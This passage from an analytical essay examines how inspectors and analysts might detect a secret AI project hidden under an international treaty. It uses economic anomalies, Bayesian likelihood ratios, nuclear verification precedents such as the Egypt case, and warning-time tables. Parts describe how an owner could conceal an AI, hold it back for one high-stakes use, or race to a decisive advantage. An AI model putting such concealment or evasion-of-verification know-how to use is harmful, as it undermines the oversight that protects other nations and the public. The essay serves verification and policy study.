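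Energy use would reveal less than it might seem. Satellites can see a giant data centre, but companies already build them openly, and one full of secret research agents looks much like one that serves customers. The essay suggests comparing a company's chips with the computing its public products need. A surplus would be an economic anomaly of a sort, but it would be hard to establish. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation GPT-5 needed for each token spanned a factor of six, and an outsider's estimate of the chips needed to serve customers could be just as uncertain. With that much uncertainty, a company could use half its chips for secret research without standing out.

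Another commenter raised competition, which may be the best reason to doubt that a company's secret would last. If several companies are close behind, the leader's secret is valuable only briefly. The two refutations of the 3-SAT conjecture in October 2026 support this, and the companies' announcements show they still value the publicity. But an intelligence explosion might take only a few months, and according to the essay, society would probably not notice and respond in time.

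### Whether a hidden advantage can be decisive

A sceptic might reply that an AI hidden well enough to escape notice is used too little to be decisive. Research on espionage gives this some support. *Spies in a Barrel* (Bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) formally models spies who hold back to avoid discovery and a government that intervenes only when their activity passes a tacitly agreed limit.

We can roughly test the reply for economic growth using the detection delays calculated earlier. An analyst who accepts one false alarm a century would take an average of 59 quarters to notice a one-point rise in annual growth, and by then the economy would be about 15% larger than it would otherwise have been. A five-point rise would take six quarters to notice and add about 7.5% in that time. Neither gain would put a country permanently out of reach of its rivals, and a fixed stock of 500,000 hidden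 chips would add only about 1.9%. The sceptic therefore seems right about a state that wants to dominate the world economy in secret.

Ultra shows why the reply fails more generally. The British hid their codebreaking but not its effects, since Germany could count its missing supply ships. Hinsley (1992) estimated that Ultra saved about 350 merchant ships in the second half of 1941, and argued that without it the Normandy landings might have had to wait until 1946. His counterfactual estimates are speculative, but Britain's heavy use of Ultra is well documented. An owner can use a secret advantage heavily if its rivals have another explanation for the results that they find easier to believe.

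An owner could also leave the AI almost unused for years, then use it once when the stakes were highest. The British did something similar with German spies. With help from Ultra, they caught the agents Germany sent to Britain and used some of them to send back reports that Germany trusted. In 1944 they used this network to mislead Germany about the Normandy landings, in what Deutsch considers by far the most important deception of the war. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be waiting. Axelrod had earlier suggested that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large. A hidden AI saved for a single cyberattack or a new weapon would leave no economic trace beforehand. The owner would be taking a risk, because a capability never used against a real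 opponent may not work as expected.

The sceptic's reply is weakest when the owner uses every gain to improve its AI. Baker and colleagues mention this possibility in their footnote on delayed impacts. Reinvesting this way largely removes the trade-off in Axelrod and Iliev's model, because outsiders don't see the research and the capability's stealth is therefore close to its persistence. When both are 0.8, the best policy is to use the capability every year, whatever the stakes.

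Research also changes the value of waiting. In the earlier example, a year's delay multiplies the resource's value by 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If research doubles the value of the AI's work each year, the multiplier becomes 1.44, and the owner gains by waiting. But the benefit of waiting depends on the AI's lead over rivals. Declared AI research would have far more computing power, so a hidden project would probably fall behind if everyone else were free to improve their models. It would have a much better chance of staying ahead under a treaty that stopped the others from improving theirs. Its lead could then grow for years without affecting any economic series, and inspectors would have to find the chips or someone willing to talk about them.

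## How much an anomaly proves

Suppose the owner of a hidden AI uses it where outsiders can see the results, and an analyst abroad notices a surge in an export from the owner's country. The analyst can't tell from the surge alone whether an AI caused it, but can work out how much it raises the probability that a hidden AI exists. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability.

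### Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to apply with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 2% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 49. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a hidden AI than if there is none. The odds of a hidden AI before considering the evidence come from the base rate, which is how common hidden AI is in general.

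Suppose 2% of countries have a hidden AI programme, and exports surge in half of those countries and a tenth of the others. Among 1,000 countries, 20 have a programme and 10 of those show a surge, as do 98 of the other 980. A country with a surge therefore has a 10 in 108 chance of having a programme, or about 9%. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a surge raises the odds of a programme from 1:49 to 5:49.

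A ratio of 5 is too high for national growth figures. In the earlier calculations, an analyst had a 16% chance of detecting the extra growth from 500,000 hidden chips and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The ratio is then 3.2, and a detection raises the chance of a hidden AI from 2% to 6%. Even this assumes that every hidden owner uses all the chips in the ordinary economy. If only one in four did, and the others left no trace, the ratio would be about 1.6 and a detection would raise the chance to only 3%.

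### Several signals at once

The likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply. If exports, foreign patent filings and drug licensing all surge, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, the combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. That raises a 2% chance of a hidden AI to about 72%.

The three signals are rarely independent, because one industrial policy can subsidise factories, patent fees and drug companies together. Suppose 8% of countries have such a policy, that it raises all three series, and that it causes most of the surges in countries without a hidden AI. Suppose also that a hidden AI raises either all three or none. All three then surge in half the countries with a hidden AI and 8% of those without, a ratio of 6.25. The chance of a hidden AI is about 11%, only slightly more than after one surge, because a country whose exports surge will probably see the other two surge as well, whether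 or not it has a hidden AI.

Three surges can be weaker evidence than one. If a hidden AI raised each series separately, as different projects succeeded, all three would surge together in only about 17% of countries with a programme. The ratio would then be about 2, because the policy explains the coincidence better than the AI does.

An anomaly is also weaker evidence if the analyst searched many data series to find it. Suppose an analyst checks 20 unrelated series, each with a 10% chance of surging without a hidden AI, and a hidden AI would raise that chance to 50% in just one of them. At least one series will surge in 88% of countries without a hidden AI and 93% of countries with one. The ratio is 1.06, so finding a surge somewhere among the 20 is almost no evidence of a hidden AI. The analyst should decide which series to watch before looking at the data.

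### Where the starting estimate comes from

The 2% is an assumption, but nuclear history gives a similar figure. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran all ran secret nuclear programmes while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 members. That is about 2% of members at some point in half a century, so the share in any one year was smaller. The count leaves out programmes nobody has found. The 190 members also include many countries that could never have built a bomb, so the share among countries able to run a large hidden AI project could be much higher.

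People disagree about whether China would cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, and compares this with Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties. The AI Futures Project thinks cheating would be a poor bet in its scenario, because a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough. A reader of the group's blog objected that China would gain from a deal whether or not the covert project succeeded, since the deal would slow the United States. But China would get that benefit by signing and would put it at risk by cheating, so the objection gives more reason to expect China to sign insincerely than to build a secret data centre.

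The table applies the same evidence to different starting estimates. The "shared cause" column uses the ratio of 6.25.

| Chance before the evidence | After one surge | After three independent surges | After three surges with a shared cause | After no surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 11% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 9% | 72% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 36% | 93% | 41% | 6% |
| 30% | 68% | 98% | 73% | 19% |

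Two governments could therefore study the same export figures, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether the country is probably cheating. More data of the same kind would narrow their disagreement only slowly, particularly if all of it reflected the same policy.

The last column shows what an analyst can learn from an ordinary economy. Exports fail to surge in half the countries with a programme and 90% of those without, so the ratio is 0.56 and the chance that a country has a programme falls from 2% to 1.1%. For the growth figures, which have a 16% chance of detection, it falls only to 1.8%. If the owner uses the AI only for AI research, surges are as common as in any other country, so the ratio is exactly 1 and an ordinary economy gives no reassurance.

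### What makes an anomaly stronger evidence

The likelihood ratio rises as ordinary causes become less likely to produce what the analyst sees. It can be high even for a sign that few hidden AIs would produce. Suppose only 1% of hidden programmes release a catalyst that no known method could have found, but such a catalyst appears in only one in 10,000 countries without a programme. The ratio is 100, and a single catalyst raises the chance of a hidden programme from 2% to 67%. The absence of one would barely lower the chance, because 99% of hidden programmes would not have released one.

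The one in 10,000 figure is hard to establish because nobody has recorded how often human chemists surprise all their colleagues. If the true figure were one in 1,000, the chance would be 17%. Specialists can narrow the figure down by trying to reproduce the product with every published method, much as Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed the Flame attack.

Gains across unrelated fields are also harder to explain by ordinary causes. A government can subsidise batteries and ships, but money alone is unlikely to give the same country a surprising proof, a better alloy and an unusually efficient chip within a year. The gains would have to be in quality rather than sales, because a cheap currency or a general boom can raise sales in every field at once.

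Staff and spending provide another check. A doubling of a laboratory's discoveries is harder to explain if it has the same chemists and equipment than if its budget has also doubled. The analyst needs to count people and experiments because accounts can mislead, as Ireland's national accounts did in 2015. Even a laboratory with the same staff and equipment might have paid a contractor abroad to do the work.

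Publicly available AI makes all of these signs weaker evidence, as it does in mathematics. An analyst has to ask whether the best permitted model could have done the work, and the answer changes every few months. If a treaty held permitted models at a fixed level, an analyst could test them on the same problem and the result would stay valid.

### How nuclear inspectors use weak signs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses open information mainly to decide where to ask questions. Its inspectors once concentrated on the sites that countries had declared, and largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how that failure led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Later discoveries, including Iran's secret work and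 a Pakistani smuggling network, showed that inspectors also needed open sources and better data analysis.

The agency's analysts now compare what a country declares with trade data, scientific papers, satellite images and news reports. When something doesn't fit, they can ask the country about it. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), inspectors investigate the suspect sites they identify, and they do this much more often under Additional Protocols because it is politically easier.

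The Arms Control Association's *IAEA* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation of Egypt began with documents that current and former Egyptian nuclear officials had published openly, describing work Egypt had not declared. The agency raised the matter in September 2004, inspected several facilities and reported in February 2005 that Egypt had irradiated small amounts of uranium in 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003, and had not declared a pilot plant built for experiments in separating plutonium. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's inspections, adds that Egypt had also failed to declare 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a material used on the way to enrichment.

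The agency's director called the failures "a matter of concern" but found no sign of a weapons programme. Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations. The papers were therefore strong evidence of undeclared work, because they contradicted Egypt's declaration, but weak evidence of a weapons programme.

Some questions stayed open much longer, even though inspectors had access. They asked Egypt in 2001 about traces of nuclear material in shielded laboratory rooms, and Egypt answered in 2003. In 2009, the IAEA had not yet verified the source of particles of highly enriched uranium, according to Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt*. Egypt suggested that they came from contaminated transport containers, and inspectors had no indication that this was wrong.

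The closest equivalent for AI is trade in chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that governments look for AI chip imports far above what a country's declared facilities need, and write that such a surge would indicate non-compliance. That claim is slightly too strong, since a dealer might be stockpiling chips or reselling them abroad. But investigators could ask where the chips had gone and check the answer. Investigators could not compare a surge in plastic exports with a declared figure, because no treaty would ask a country to declare how skilled its chemists are.

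### What to do about an ambiguous sign

Baker and colleagues list five responses to inconclusive evidence about an AI agreement, ordered roughly from least to most severe. They are thinking of evidence such as whistleblowers' hints and odd test results, and they note that anomalies may have legitimate explanations. Some of their responses suit economic anomalies better than others.

The mildest response to an anomaly is to request clarification. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides, who can deal with ambiguities before they lead to accusations. This would work fairly well for the catalyst. The commission could ask to see laboratory notebooks and the dates of failed experiments, and to speak to the chemists. A false history of several years' research is hard to invent in detail, although a capable AI could help to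 write one.

A focused investigation would concentrate on the organisations or people under suspicion, with more interviews, inspections and intelligence work. An economic anomaly can help by identifying a company, so that investigators know whose engineers to interview even if they have no idea where to search for hidden chips. The burden of being investigated also gives a country a reason to keep clear records and avoid suspicion.

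If that failed, inspectors could use methods that the agreement normally rules out. They might make compliance tests reveal more information, let more people examine what the country had declared or, at the extreme, read a developer's code. Each step would reduce the confidentiality that persuaded the country to accept inspections.

Baker and colleagues also describe precautionary pauses, in which a country switches off some or all of its AI data centres during an investigation. A pause can stop a violation that uses declared chips, but a secret data centre would keep running. Pausing in response to an economic anomaly would therefore be expensive and would mostly affect machines that had not caused it.

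The last response is a partial penalty, or a penalty that the other parties impose only with some probability. It is meant to stop a country from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. This makes sense when the country controls how ambiguous its behaviour looks, but much less sense for a single export surge. At a 9% chance of a hidden AI, about ten of every eleven countries penalised would be innocent.

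Even a successful inspection can leave doubt. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a violator who spreads thousands of chips across many small sites. If inspectors found one site, the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI has since tightened its draft treaty, described earlier, to limit the chips' total memory as well as their speed, which would force a violator to use about five times as many sites. It also thinks inspectors might find evidence linking one site to the rest.

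### How much evidence is enough

A government that wants to act on a suspicion has to weigh two mistakes. If H is the harm it would prevent by acting against a real hidden programme, and C is the cost of acting against an innocent country, it should act when

chance of a hidden AI > C ÷ (C + H)

If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the cost, the threshold is 10%, just above the 9% chance implied by one export surge. That chance is enough to justify asking a question, which costs little, but sanctions need much better evidence.

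People who think a hidden AI could give its owner a lasting advantage put H very high. If H is 99 times C, the threshold falls to 1%, which is below the 2% chance assumed before the analyst sees any anomaly. A government that believed this would have reason to act against every capable rival, and economic anomalies would hardly affect its decision. Acting against every capable rival seems a bad policy mainly because C can be very large too. A false accusation might end the treaty, and the rivals would then race openly towards the AI that the accuser feared.

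Those who worry more about intrusion start with what inspectors would have to see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A country has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worse for technologies that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and deeply integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to count from above, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

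By that standard, investigating an economic anomaly would be among the most intrusive kinds of verification. An inspector in an AI data centre needs to learn what the chips are computing, while one investigating how a company found its catalyst needs to learn the company's most valuable trade secrets. That inspector may also come from a country with rival chemical firms. A government could easily suspect that its competitor had invented the anomaly to get access to those secrets.

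Daley describes how such fears can reinforce themselves. A country that fears spying restricts access, which makes it harder to tell whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country then use that uncertainty to demand more inspections. To slow this cycle, he would design checks that reveal as little as possible beyond compliance, and have both sides test the methods before they argue about treaty terms. Such checks are more promising for chips, where a device could confirm how much computing a cluster had done, than for a chemist's notebook.

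The 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban show how political the standard can become. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so they faced much the same problem as an analyst trying to explain an export surge. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

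Better instruments have not ended such arguments. According to ABC 17 News, US officials say that China secretly carried out an explosive nuclear test in June 2020, despite announcing a moratorium in 1996. NPR reported that the test-ban treaty's organisation had seen no seismic evidence of a test, and that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, found no sign of one in public data. The officials may have secret evidence, but other governments can't judge it. Export statistics would leave far more room for dispute than a worldwide network of sensors built to detect explosions.

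Good evidence can also get a weak response. Goldschmidt calls Egypt's failures, and similar ones that South Korea admitted in 2004, clear violations that received little attention because Iran's programme was more spectacular.

### Whether the answer would come in time

Wasil and colleagues want verification to detect a violation before the country gains any meaningful advantage from it. Economic evidence can almost never meet that standard, because the advantage is what produces the evidence. The US National Academies describe the purpose of monitoring for secret nuclear weapons as timely warning, which is easier to achieve. An economic trace could still be useful if it appeared while other governments had time to respond:

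warning = time the project needs − time before it uses the AI openly − detection delay − time to investigate

A hidden project under a strict treaty might take more than a decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a country with 1.5% of its chips hidden would need that long to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The example below assumes a ten-year project whose owner starts using the AI for ordinary products after three years. It allows six months for the investigation, roughly the time the Egyptian one took to reach its first report. The delays come from the earlier examples.

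| Trace | Delay after first use | Warning before the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A chip on sale | 21 months | Nearly 5 years |
| A published patent application | 2 years | 4½ years |
| A drug trial in a public registry | 2 years | 4½ years |
| An approved drug | 12 years | None (5½ years late) |
| One extra point of annual growth | 15 years | None (8½ years late) |

The useful rows assume that the analyst recognises the product's importance as soon as it appears. They also assume that the owner starts selling things seven years before the project succeeds, although the owner doesn't need to. An owner that did only AI research until the end would leave no warning in any row.

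The ten years also depend on the treaty, because it would slow the spread of better algorithms to the hidden project. According to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a company with no such limits and far more chips might complete an intelligence explosion within months. A chip that its AI designed on the first day would go on sale more than a year after the explosion ended. Daley writes that inspectors who find a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model likewise have information but not a warning.
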